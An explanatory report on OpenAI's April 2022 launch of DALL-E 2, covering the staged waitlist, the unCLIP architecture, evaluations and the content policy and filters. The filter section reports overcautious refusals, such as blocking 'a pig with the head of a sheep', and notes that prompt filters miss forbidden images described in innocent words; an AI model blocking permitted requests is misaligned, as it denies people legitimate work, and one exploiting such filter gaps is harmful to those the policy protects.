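# The launch of DALL-E 2 in April 2022: the model, the waitlist and the content policy

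## What OpenAI announced and who could use it

DALL-E 2 is a text-to-image model. The user types a description of a picture, called a prompt, and seconds later gets a handful of images to choose from. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco with close ties to Microsoft, announced the model on 6 April 2022. At first, only a few hundred people chosen by OpenAI could use it. Anyone else could join a waitlist, which the company kept until the end of September.

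OpenAI deliberately opened DALL-E 2 slowly, admitting successively larger groups of users and monitoring what they did with it. It counted this approach, called staged release, among its safeguards, along with its filters and the content policy that every user had to accept.

### The first DALL-E

The name DALL-E combines Salvador Dalí, the surrealist painter, with WALL-E, the robot in the Pixar film. OpenAI first used it in January 2021 for an earlier system. The post introducing that system, *DALL·E*, describes it as a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, the company's text-writing model (parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI trained it on pairs of images and captions. GPT-3 writes by predicting what comes next in a text, and the first DALL-E drew in much the same way. Prafulla Dhariwal, a research scientist at OpenAI, told The Verge that the team had compressed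 images into "a series of words" and trained the model to continue the series, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produces fantastical images of most anything you can imagine*.

The results were odd and often charming. VentureBeat led its 2021 report with a baby daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog, and also mentioned a cube with the texture of a porcupine. The model could combine things that had never been photographed together and add details that a caption only implied, such as a shadow. But the pictures were small, at 256 pixels on each side. In *Move over, Photoshop*, a report for Fortune, Jeremy Kahn (2022) described them as cartoonish, often with a plain background.

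Reports differ on whether the public could ever use this first version. Engadget wrote that anybody could play with it on OpenAI's website. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*, published in the weeks after the DALL-E 2 launch, said OpenAI had still not released it. The most likely explanation is that visitors could browse prompts and results that OpenAI had prepared, but could not type their own prompts.

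### What OpenAI published on 6 April 2022

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on Twitter and on a new web page, with a video about how the system works and a photorealistic picture of an astronaut riding a horse. It also published a research paper, a report on risks and a sign-up form for the waitlist.

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, by Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), describes the design, in which one model turns the caption into a numerical summary of a possible image and another generates a picture from that summary. Pamela Mishkin and four colleagues wrote *DALL·E 2 Preview – Risks and Limitations*, also known as the system card, specifically for the preview. In its opening lines, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, they offer initial findings on the model's risks and the measures OpenAI was taking against them. Ramesh and colleagues refer readers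 to the system card and say that the risks of such a model depend on where a company deploys it and who has access.

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. MobileSyrup reproduces the company's announcement tweet with that date, and Kahn's report in Fortune is time-stamped 10 a.m. that day. Some later accounts date the launch to 13 April, which is when the paper reached arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them. OpenAI had released the paper a week earlier.

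OpenAI showed three functions. The basic one was generating images from a prompt, now at 1024 × 1024 pixels. The company advertised this as four times the resolution of the first DALL-E, which is true of each side, but the whole image has sixteen times as many pixels. In a comparison published on OpenAI's web page *DALL·E 2*, evaluators looked at 1,000 images from each model and preferred the new one for photorealism 88.8% of the time and for matching the caption 71.7% of the time. OpenAI ran the test itself and compared the new model with its own from fifteen months earlier, so the figures mostly show the company's progress over that period.

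A new editing feature, known as inpainting, let a user mark part of a picture and describe what should be there instead. The model would redraw that part to fit the rest, including shadows and reflections. Smithsonian Magazine described a demonstration in which Alex Nichol, one of the researchers who built the system, took a picture of a teddy bear playing a trumpet underwater, erased the trumpet and had the model put in a guitar. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 image generator creates fantastic images from text-based descriptions* (2022) gives more domestic examples, such as replacing a picture on a wall or adding a glass of water to a table. The feature also works on photographs that a user uploads, which is one reason it worried people more than generation did.

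The last function worked from images instead of text. The model could make variations on an image, keeping the subject and style while changing the details, and it could blend two images into a third.

### What OpenAI said it was for

Nichol described the system to Kahn as a tool that product designers, artists and people who make magazine covers might use for brainstorming or for finished work, and that game companies might want for scenes and characters. The hope was to "democratize" the making of images. OpenAI wrote on its web page that it hoped the model would help people express themselves, and that the model also helps the company learn how advanced AI systems see and understand the world.

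Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders, told Kahn that DALL-E 2 was an important step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. The argument is that an AGI would need concepts that are not tied to one medium, so that it could connect a word with a set of images and the images with the word. A system that has learned only from text lacks half of that connection. DALL-E 2 was an attempt to build the connection, and drawing what a sentence describes is a way to demonstrate it. This is a reason to build the model even if nobody buys its pictures. The argument doesn't establish that the model understood its prompts in the sense Sutskever meant, and Kahn's article reports that it sometimes put a red cube below a blue one when asked to put the red one on top.

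Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his personal blog that DALL-E 2 seemed to "understand" (his quotation marks) concepts and their relations at many levels. He also expected AI to make some jobs "not very relevant". He said DALL-E 2 might be an early example because it could produce a complete work, while Copilot, OpenAI's aid for programmers, was still far from writing a full program.

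Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, said in Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) that some researchers at the company were also keen to release the system because they saw competitors catching up.

### The red team and the first users

In February 2022, before the announcement, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to serve as a red team, looking for the model's flaws and possible misuses. One of their main suggestions, Vox reported, was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so. Lama Ahmad, who worked on policy at the company, later told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that it had also consulted people at universities and civil society organisations before deployment. Their subjects included disinformation, bias, violent content and harmful imagery involving children.

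The advice makes sense because OpenAI had already found biases in the model that it could not remove without causing other problems. Flaws that remain at launch do less damage among a few hundred people the company can reach than among a million it can't.

OpenAI called the period that began on 6 April a research preview. Users could make pictures only for non-commercial purposes. The company described DALL-E 2 as a research project and, as The Decoder noted, did not offer it through its API, the programming interface that other businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their products.

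Vox reported that about 400 people got access, including OpenAI employees and board members as well as hand-picked academics and creatives. OpenAI's own figure is 200 "artists, researchers, and trusted users", according to the timeline in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the post with which the company later ended the waitlist.

The two counts are probably compatible. Analytics India Magazine broke down a maximum of 400 people into 200 OpenAI employees, ten creatives, 165 "company friends" and a few researchers. The three exact figures add up to 375, leaving about 25 researchers. Without the employees, 200 people remain, the number in the timeline. If this reading is right, the timeline describes the group a little too favorably. More than four in five of the 200 were company friends, a category that included board members, some Microsoft staff, and friends and relatives of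 employees, while one in twenty were artists, whom OpenAI named first.

OpenAI capped the number of users to keep the volume of pictures low enough for people to review them and to study attempts at misuse. The company acknowledged that access was not inclusive and that an early look at the technology might favour some groups over others, but judged limited access to be right overall as a starting point. Brundage defended having outside users at all, telling Vox that much of what goes wrong with a system is hard to predict, "so it's valuable to get in contact with reality". A group made up largely of colleagues and their friends could show how the tool behaved in ordinary use, but would tell OpenAI less about determined abuse.

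Reports conflict on how much each user could generate a day. An NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2022) gives the limit as 50 images, set to reduce the strain on OpenAI's servers. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*, by a reporter whom OpenAI let into the preview in June, gives it as 50 requests, each of which returned ten images until OpenAI cut the number to six that week. The Platformer figure fits the totals better. Users had made over 3 million images by 18 May, six weeks after the launch, while 400 people making 50 images a day would have produced at most 840,000.

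### How this differed from GPT-3

OpenAI had first opened GPT-3 to a limited group of vetted developers and companies, and dropped the waitlist only in November 2021. In the Risks and Limitations document, OpenAI presented the DALL-E 2 preview as a continuation of that approach, which it called structured capability access. Under this approach, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and decides who may use it and how.

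Unlike GPT-3's first customers, the first users of DALL-E 2 could not use it commercially. OpenAI also changed the order of testing and release. Companies were already using GPT-3 while scholars were still probing it for bias, and OpenAI knew that the model disproportionately associated Muslims with violence. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told Vox in 2021 that the strategy so far had been to study bias and allow commercial use in parallel, and that "maybe that should change for future models". For DALL-E 2, a red team tested the model first, then OpenAI ran a preview without customers, and only after that did it open the model to the paying public. Vox called the change a positive step but doubted that even a limited launch was justified.

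### From the waitlist to open sign-up

The copy of OpenAI's timeline now on its website gives the wrong dates for the later steps. It places the start of the preview in March 2022, the first weekly intake from the waitlist in April and the paid beta in June. An archived copy of the same post by OpenAI (2022) has April, May and July, which match the company's dated announcements. Every entry in the live version except the last, September 2022, is one month too early, including the first DALL-E, which is listed under December 2020.

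On 18 May, Joanne Jang (2022) announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI would begin admitting up to 1,000 people from the waitlist each week. The company hoped to raise the rate as it gained confidence in its safety system. The terms of the preview still applied, including a request not to share photorealistic pictures with faces in them. In June a spokeswoman told Platformer that users numbered in the low thousands, which is about what a few weeks of admissions at that rate would produce. She also said that OpenAI had not decided whether or how to make DALL-E more widely available. The Decoder had reported in April that a market launch was due in the summer.

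OpenAI launched the beta on 20 July and said in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people from the waitlist over the following weeks. At the rate it was admitting people in May, that would have taken about nineteen years. The beta introduced credits. Users got 50 free in the first month and 15 in each month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each credit covered one prompt and returned four images, so an image bought this way cost a little over three cents. The NPR story treats each credit as a single image, which makes the service look four times as expensive. Artists in financial need could apply for subsidised access.

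OpenAI ended the non-commercial rule the same day. Users gained the right to sell and reprint the pictures they made, including those from the research preview. DALL-E 2 had become a commercial product in fifteen weeks. Kahn had observed in April that OpenAI's advances in language often did so within about 18 months.

On 28 September (SiliconANGLE, 2022), OpenAI removed the waitlist, so anyone could sign up and start at once. OpenAI said that months of limited use had helped it improve its filters and its detection of misuse, and that these improvements made wider access possible. By then more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, and several customers were testing an API.

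## How DALL-E 2 turns a description into an image

DALL-E 2 turns a caption into a numerical summary in the format used by CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 for matching pictures with text. Ramesh and colleagues named the design unCLIP because it runs CLIP backwards, from the numbers to a picture.

The model that people used during the preview differed slightly from those in the paper. OpenAI trained this production version, which was similar in size, for longer and on a larger dataset, and changed the architecture to add features such as inpainting. The sizes and scores in the paper are for the research models.

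### CLIP and its embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an image or a text. CLIP consists of two networks, one that computes embeddings from images and another that computes them from text. OpenAI trained the two networks together so that an image and its caption would get similar embeddings.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained CLIP on 32,768 pairs at a time. At each step they adjusted the networks to make each image's embedding more similar to that of its own text and less similar to those of the other 32,767 texts. They measured this with cosine similarity, which treats embeddings as arrows and is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

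The team had first tried to train a network to predict captions word by word. Matching images with whole captions was about twelve times as efficient. It is also an easier task, and a model can do well at it without recording everything in the picture.

For DALL-E 2, OpenAI trained a new CLIP on about 650 million images. Each of its embeddings contains 1,024 numbers. To see what these encode, Ramesh and colleagues reduced the embeddings of a few pictures to their 20 most important components, generated new pictures from those, and then added components back. For one scene, the first components seemed to encode only that there was food and perhaps a container, while later ones specified tomatoes and a bottle.

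### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise. Researchers add random noise to real images, from a slight grain to complete static, and train a network to predict that noise. To make a new image, the system starts from pure static and uses the network's predictions to remove a little noise at a time. Small steps make the problem manageable because there are far fewer plausible ways to make a noisy image slightly cleaner than there are pictures that could lie behind pure static.

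GLIDE, OpenAI's text-to-image model of December 2021, works this way (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021). Its network receives the caption along with the noisy image, so that it can remove noise to suit the words. GLIDE took about as much computing power to train as the first DALL-E, but has 3.5 billion parameters instead of 12 billion. DALL-E 2 uses a modified GLIDE for its drawing stage.

### One caption, step by step

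One of the captions in the paper is "a teddy bear on a skateboard in times square". CLIP first computes a text embedding from it. The caption doesn't specify details such as the colour of the bear, the weather or the camera angle. The embedding of a picture would reflect a particular choice for each of these, so it can't be the same as the embedding of the caption.

A model called the prior produces the embedding of an image that could plausibly go with the caption. It is also a diffusion model, but it works on the 1,024 numbers of an embedding instead of on pixels. It starts from random numbers and refines them in 64 steps. It does this twice, and the system keeps the candidate whose dot product with the text embedding is higher (the dot product is the total after multiplying the two lists number by number).

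Ramesh and colleagues trained the prior to minimise this loss:

L = E[ ‖f(zᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾, t, y) − zᵢ‖² ]

Here zᵢ is the CLIP embedding of a training image (the i stands for "image"), y is the image's caption, and zᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the embedding after t steps of added noise. The function f is the network's estimate of the clean embedding. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared errors over all the numbers in the embedding, and E is the average over training images and amounts of noise. Most diffusion models predict the noise, but Ramesh and colleagues got better results by training the prior to predict the clean embedding directly.

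The decoder then uses the chosen embedding and the caption to generate a 64 × 64 pixel image in 250 steps. Two more diffusion models, the upsamplers, enlarge this to 256 × 256 and then to 1024 × 1024. They work from the smaller image alone, because adding the caption brought no benefit. To make the upsamplers more robust, OpenAI slightly corrupted the small images they were trained on.

| Model | What it produces | Parameters | Steps |
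|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | CLIP image embedding | 1 billion | 64 |
| Decoder | 64 × 64 image | 3.5 billion | 250 |
| First upsampler | 256 × 256 image | 700 million | 27 |
| Second upsampler | 1024 × 1024 image | 300 million | 15 |

Without CLIP, DALL-E 2 has 5.5 billion parameters, less than half as many as the first DALL-E. OpenAI trained all four models on the first DALL-E's dataset of about 250 million images. Adding the noisier images from CLIP's dataset had made the generated pictures worse.

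Splitting the job in two is mathematically sound, as Ramesh and colleagues show in one line:

P(x|y) = P(x, zᵢ|y) = P(x|zᵢ, y) P(zᵢ|y)

A text-to-image model has to learn P(x|y), the probability of an image x given a caption y. CLIP always computes the same embedding zᵢ from the same image, so including the embedding adds no information, and P(x|y) equals P(x, zᵢ|y). The chain rule of probability splits this into P(zᵢ|y), the probability of the embedding given the caption, times P(x|zᵢ, y), the probability of the image given both. The prior learns the first and the decoder learns the second. If both learned perfectly, drawing an embedding from the prior and then an image from the decoder would produce images with exactly the probabilities in P(x|y).

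The system could generate images without a prior. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small decoder that worked from CLIP's text embeddings and compared it with a small version of the full system. Human evaluators preferred the full system 57.0% of the time for photorealism and 53.1% for matching the caption, both with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The prior therefore made the images somewhat more realistic, but its benefit for caption matching was at the limit of what the test could detect.

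### Guidance

Diffusion models tend to produce better images when something exaggerates the influence of the caption. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to do this with a single network. During training, the developers blank out the caption some of the time, so the network learns to predict noise both with a caption and without one. During generation it makes both predictions at every step, and the system combines them:

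ε̂ = ε(xₜ|∅) + s · (ε(xₜ|c) − ε(xₜ|∅))

In this formula, xₜ is the partly cleaned image, ε(xₜ|c) is the noise that the network predicts given the caption c, and ε(xₜ|∅) is its prediction with the caption blank. The guidance scale s multiplies the difference between the two predictions, which is the caption's contribution. At s = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the caption, and at s = 3 the result is three times as far from the blank-caption prediction.

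DALL-E 2's decoder takes in a CLIP embedding as well as the caption, and OpenAI randomly blanked out each of them during training. It blanked out the caption 50% of the time. Ramesh and colleagues give the rate for the embedding as 10% in one passage and 5% in another.

Ho and Salimans found that guidance improves image quality but reduces diversity. Ramesh and colleagues illustrate the loss of diversity with the prompt "A green vase filled with red roses sitting on top of table". As they increased the guidance in GLIDE, its pictures converged on similar colours, sizes and camera angles. In DALL-E 2, the prior determines the content before the decoder starts, and does so differently each time. Guiding the decoder improved the lighting and shadows without reducing variety, which is probably the best argument for the two-stage design.

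### Variations, blends and edits

DALL-E 2 can also make variations of an existing picture by computing its CLIP embedding and decoding it with some randomness at each step. The features captured in the embedding stay roughly the same, and the rest changes. Ramesh and colleagues could also recover the original almost exactly by switching the randomness off and starting from a particular noise pattern, which they found by running the decoder in reverse. That noise holds the details that the embedding leaves out.

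DALL-E 2 blends two pictures by rotating from one picture's embedding towards the other's and decoding points along the way. Although these intermediate embeddings don't come from real images, they decode into pictures that combine the content and style of both originals.

Because CLIP puts images and text in the same space, a user can also edit an image with words. Suppose a user has a photo of a landscape in winter and wants it in autumn. The system computes text embeddings for "a photo of a landscape in winter" and "a photo of a landscape in fall" and subtracts the first from the second. The difference is a direction that roughly represents the change of season. The system rotates the photo's embedding towards it, typically a quarter to half of the way, and decodes the result into a new image. Ramesh and colleagues used the same method to turn an adult lion into a cub and a Victorian house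 into a modern one.

Inpainting does not use this arithmetic. Nichol and colleagues had added it to GLIDE by erasing random regions of training images and training the model to fill them in from the caption and the rest of the image.

### How good the pictures were

Ramesh and colleagues compared their system mainly with GLIDE. Evaluators saw pairs of images, one from each model, and picked the more photorealistic image or the one that better matched a caption. To measure diversity, the researchers showed them two grids of sixteen images for the same caption and asked which was more varied. Evaluators could also answer "Not sure", which counted as half a win for each model under the GLIDE paper's protocol. Each result is based on about 1,000 comparisons.

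In comparisons with GLIDE, DALL-E 2 won 48.9% of the time on photorealism, 45.3% on caption match and 70.5% on diversity, with margins of error of about three points. The two models tied on photorealism, GLIDE matched captions better, and DALL-E 2 produced much more varied images. The researchers also tried a prior that predicts the embedding piece by piece, much as GPT-3 predicts text, but it did worse on all three measures.

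Ramesh and colleagues repeated the comparison at several guidance scales to check whether GLIDE could be as varied as DALL-E 2 with less guidance. At a scale of 2.0, GLIDE came very close to DALL-E 2 on photorealism and caption match, but its pictures were still less diverse.

GLIDE had already beaten the first DALL-E 87% of the time on photorealism and 69% on caption match, within three points of DALL-E 2's results in the launch-page comparison. The tests may have differed in their details, but most of the progress in realism since the first DALL-E seems to have come with GLIDE, four months before DALL-E 2 launched.

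Researchers also score image models automatically, usually with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They run a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, an image-recognition network, and record how it responds to each image. FID is the distance between the two sets of responses:

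FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The averages of the two sets are μ₁ and μ₂. The covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the responses vary within each set, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower score is better. A model that produced the same flawless photograph every time would score badly, because its images would not vary as real ones do.

On MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, DALL-E 2 reached an FID of 10.39 (lower is better), against 12.24 for GLIDE and about 28 for the first DALL-E. All three scores are zero-shot, meaning OpenAI had not trained the models on that collection. DALL-E 2's score was the best zero-shot result at the time, though Make-A-Scene, a rival trained on MS-COCO, scored 7.55. Since variety improves FID and the evaluators saw no gain in realism over GLIDE, DALL-E 2's better score probably reflects more diverse pictures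 rather than more realistic ones.

### What an embedding keeps and loses

Researchers can find out what CLIP records about a picture by using the decoder to turn the picture's embedding back into images. Ramesh and colleagues did this with a photograph of a Granny Smith apple that had a label reading "iPod" stuck to it. CLIP can also classify an image by comparing its embedding with those of several possible descriptions. With Granny Smith, iPod and pizza as the options, it gave iPod a probability of 99.98% and Granny Smith 0.02%. Radford and colleagues had found that CLIP learns to read text in images, and here the label affected the classification more than the fruit did. But when Ramesh and colleagues decoded the same embedding, the resulting images showed apples and never an iPod.

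This is less strange given that CLIP multiplies its similarity scores by up to 100 before converting them into percentages. At that maximum, a gap of less than 0.09 in cosine similarity is enough to produce a split of 99.98% to 0.02%. The embedding could be only a little closer to "iPod" than to "Granny Smith" and still contain nearly everything about the apple.

Kahn correctly reported that the new system, unlike earlier ones, identified an apple labelled "pizza" as an apple. The new CLIP gave "apple" a probability of 94.33% in that case, but it failed almost completely when the apple was labelled "iPod".

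DALL-E 2 did worse than GLIDE on the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Ramesh and colleagues suspected that a CLIP embedding records that a scene contains red, blue and two cubes, but not which cube is which colour. To check, they used the same method, decoding the embeddings of pictures that posed this kind of problem. Even without a caption to misread, the decoder swapped the colours of objects and in one case got their relative sizes wrong.

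A likely reason is how CLIP was trained. It had to pick the right caption out of 32,768, but the others were mostly about something else, so it rarely had to tell a red cube on a blue one from a blue cube on a red one. The decoder receives the full caption as well as the embedding. The researchers kept the caption partly in the hope that it would help with such prompts, but it helped little.

DALL-E 2 garbled written text, drawing signs with jumbled letters for the prompt "A sign that says deep learning". Ramesh and colleagues thought the embedding might not capture spelling precisely. They also pointed to how the system splits prompts into common chunks of letters and gives each chunk a code, which hides its spelling. The model can therefore learn to spell a chunk only from training images that show it written out.

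DALL-E 2's images of crowded scenes such as Times Square lacked fine detail. The researchers attributed this to the decoder's small first image, which has only one pixel for every 256 in the finished picture, so the upsamplers must fill in the rest. They wrote that a larger first image should help, but that the model would then take more computing power to train and run.

### OpenAI's later image models

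OpenAI has since largely overcome these weaknesses. In March 2025 it built an image generator into GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Its announcement, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), includes a prompt for a grid of sixteen objects in a fixed order, including a blue star, a red triangle and an orange cat in a black baseball cap. OpenAI showed the best of five attempts. According to the company, the model could handle 10 to 20 objects, while other systems struggled with five to eight. Another prompt was for a pole covered in street signs, some with a full sentence of specified text.

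ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed in April 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes better rendering of fine detail and dense text. The model can also reason about a prompt before it draws. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* explains that this includes planning the composition and deciding where objects go relative to each other, which the cube prompt required.

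DALL-E 2's lettering was too illegible for it to answer questions in writing within an image, but OpenAI's image model could do this by September 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the new model was told to answer biology and cybersecurity questions by drawing a picture that contained its reasoning and a final answer. Testers then graded the final answer.

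Researchers still test whether image models attach the right properties to the right objects, but they now use harder prompts. *InfiHall-Bench*, a benchmark from November 2026, has 411 prompts that each combine at least two visual skills. Of these, 302 check properties such as colour and material, and 337 check spatial relations such as above and below.

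## The content policy, the filters and the watermark

OpenAI enforced its content policy with filters, monitoring and human review, but the policy covered much more than the software could recognise.

### The rules in April 2022

The DALL-E 2 page now on OpenAI's website has been revised and mentions the July beta, so the best evidence for the earlier wording comes from people who quoted it at the time. Bogdana Rakova, a senior fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, quoted it in an essay she wrote while only a few people had access. The policy first banned making or posting "images that are not G-rated or that could cause harm" (G is the American rating for films suitable for children). It then listed eleven forbidden categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, public and personal health, and spam.

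Engadget reported that users could not make images involving nudity, obscenity, extremist ideology or "major conspiracies or events related to major ongoing ...". Russia had invaded Ukraine six weeks before the launch, so this presumably ruled out pictures of the war. By July the political rule also covered ballot boxes, protests and any image that might influence the political process, according to Michigan Public. Because the rule banned the whole subject, OpenAI did not have to judge what each picture was for, but a drawing of a protest for a history book was banned along with a fake news photograph.

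Engadget also wrote that users could not export their pictures to a third-party platform. This rule was probably meant to stop people from offering DALL-E 2's pictures through their own apps or services. It almost certainly didn't apply to social media, because OpenAI later published figures on images that users had shared publicly.

### The risks OpenAI described

In the Risks and Limitations document, OpenAI warned that without enough safeguards, people could use such models to make "a wide range of deceptive and otherwise harmful content". In the same passage, which the AI Incident Database quotes, OpenAI added that the models could affect how people perceive the authenticity of content in general. That could happen even if few people made fakes, since anyone who knows fakes are easy to make has reason to doubt a real photograph.

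OpenAI also acknowledged that DALL-E 2 "inherits various biases from its training data" and sometimes reinforces stereotypes. *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*, a Vice article that a user reposted on OpenAI's forum, quotes the passage. Vox reproduced two of OpenAI's examples, in which the prompt for lawyers produced mostly white men and the prompt for a flight attendant produced women. *No quick fix*, a news report reposted by America's Black Holocaust Museum, adds that "a builder" produced only men.

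Filters could not address one of the risks in the document. OpenAI wrote that even a harmless preview could lead others to invest more in the technology by showing what it could do.

### Removing images from the training data

OpenAI's first safeguard was to filter the training data before training the model. The company built classifiers, models that sort images into categories, to find graphic violence and sexual content, and deleted the images they flagged. In a post about this work, OpenAI explains that it started with a few hundred example images that did and did not belong in each category. To reduce false alarms, people then checked images that a classifier had marked as violent or sexual. To find images that the classifier was missing, the team trained hundreds of versions of it on different parts of the labelled data and noted which violent or sexual images they tended to get wrong.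 The team then searched the unlabelled data for similar images and had people label those too.

OpenAI set the classifiers to remove too much rather than too little, because it reasoned that it could train a model on new material later but would find it much harder to remove something the model had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images. That is at least ten million images, most of which did not violate the content policy.

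To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, its earlier image model, with the same settings, one on the filtered data and the other on the full dataset. The filtered version generally produced less graphic and explicit content when asked for it, though OpenAI does not report how much less. The filters covered only violence and sexual content, and a model can still learn to draw a protest or a forged news photograph from harmless images.

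### How the filters reduced the number of women

In the same test, the unfiltered model drew more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", while the filtered model drew men almost exclusively. OpenAI suggested two causes for this side effect: the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. Either would make the filters delete more pictures of women. Vox pointed out that OpenAI had wanted to remove sexual content partly because it could harm women disproportionately, but the filtering led the model to draw fewer women.

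The filters looked only at images, but every image had a caption, so OpenAI could measure their effect by counting words in the captions. Filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The ratio of "woman" to "man" therefore fell by about 8.5%, which seems too small to explain the CEO pictures by itself. The filters may have removed far more women from some kinds of picture than from others, and guidance, which makes images for the same prompt more alike, may have exaggerated the imbalance.

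To correct for this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. Its post gives the example of a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, two cats remain for every dog. Doubling the weight of each dog picture has the same effect as showing it to the model twice, and restores the balance.

In the real dataset, nobody had to pick out the affected groups by hand. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered dataset or the filtered one, with both equally likely at the outset. It then gave each image x in the filtered dataset the weight

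w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier puts the probability that a picture came from the unfiltered dataset at 0.8, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Pictures of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each one that passed the filter counts four times.

This works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A classifier that learned exactly which images the filters delete would give every image in the filtered dataset the same weight, because all of them had passed, and this would correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model. It could recognise broad kinds of picture that had lost many examples, but could not predict whether the filters would delete a particular image.

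After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within 1% of their original values, one slightly lower and the other slightly higher. The post lists its figures in an inconsistent order, so it's unclear which word rose and which fell, but the gap between the two changes shrank from eight percentage points to two. OpenAI also found that the reweighted model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had shown a problem.

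The method corrects only the bias that the filters introduced, not the unfiltered model's tendency to draw too few female CEOs. Later in the preview, OpenAI introduced a technique for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique. New Scientist reported that the system seemed to be quietly adding words such as "black" and "female" to prompts. If so, the technique changed the prompts without changing the model's associations.

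### Removing duplicates

OpenAI also wanted to stop the model from copying its training images, which could infringe copyright or expose private photographs. The company used an earlier internal model to generate pictures for 50,000 captions from the training data, then compared each picture with the original. It found a few hundred copies, almost all of them simple graphics. All had near-duplicates in the dataset, such as the same drawing of a clock showing different times.

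To avoid comparing every image with every other, OpenAI sorted the images into clusters of similar ones and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. In a trial on a small part of the data, a single sorting into 1,024 clusters found 85% of the duplicate pairs. Five different sortings found 97%, because a pair that one sorting separates may end up together in another. If the clusters were equal in size, five sortings would need about one two-hundredth as many comparisons as checking every pair.

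The process removed almost a quarter of the dataset, far more than the filters for sex and violence did. Evaluators still slightly preferred the pictures from a model trained on the smaller dataset. When OpenAI repeated the test with 50,000 captions, it found no copies, even when it compared each new picture with the whole training set.

### Prompt and upload filters

OpenAI checked prompts and uploaded images before DALL-E 2 generated anything. The prompt filter produced some odd refusals. The New York Times' *Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command* (2022) reported that the system declined to draw "a pig with the head of a sheep". OpenAI said the combination of "pig" and "head" had most likely triggered its anti-bullying filters. A picture of a real person's head on a pig's body could well be bullying, but the filter seems to have reacted to the two words alone, even though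 the prompt specified a sheep's head.

Rakova had a similar experience when an artist friend with access to the preview was taking requests. She asked for "OpenAI's DALL-E 2 feelings for environmental degradation". The system displayed a warning that the request might not follow the content policy and a suggestion to try another. Rakova could not tell whether it had treated the prompt as political, as deceptive or, because of the word "degradation", as harassment. A more specific message would have helped her, but also people looking for ways around the filter.

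The prompt filter could block direct requests for forbidden images, but it was much less effective when someone described the same image in innocent words, because it ran before there was an image to check. Kahn reported at launch that OpenAI also applied rule-based filters and human review to the generated images. But OpenAI mentions only prompts and uploads as grounds for refusing to generate, and lists monitoring separately, so much of this checking probably happened after users had seen the images.

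OpenAI later made checking finished images a standard step. The *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from October 2023, describes filters on both the prompt and the model's output. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, from April 2026, describes classifiers that check the request and any input images, followed by an analysis of the result before the user sees it. This last check can catch a forbidden image produced by an innocent prompt, but it doesn't help when the text classifier has already blocked a harmless request, such as the one for the sheep-headed pig.

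### Three measures on faces

OpenAI said it had used "advanced techniques" to prevent photorealistic images of real people's faces, including those of public figures. Its launch page mentions these techniques alongside the removal of explicit training data but does not explain how they worked. Removing duplicate images from the training data would have helped to stop the model from reproducing a particular photograph, but would have done little to stop the model from learning a celebrity's face from thousands of different photographs.

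The system also blocked prompts containing certain names, so users couldn't, in Engadget's example, make a picture of Christopher Walken eating a churro in the Sistine Chapel. A block on names can't stop users from describing a famous person without naming them. OpenAI had a related problem with an early version of DALL-E 3, which sometimes drew public figures when the prompt named nobody.

OpenAI asked early users not to share photorealistic pictures with faces, a much broader restriction because it included faces of people who did not exist. Users could still generate these pictures. Jang linked the request to OpenAI's work on the biases that the model had inherited from its training data, and asked users to report problematic images. She wrote that OpenAI believed the practice had limited harm effectively, but she gave no figures.

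OpenAI dropped this request on 21 June 2022, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*. During the preview, OpenAI also began rejecting uploads with realistic faces, then allowed them again after improving its safety system. The Decoder reported that one reconstructive surgeon had used the editing feature to show patients how they might look after an operation.

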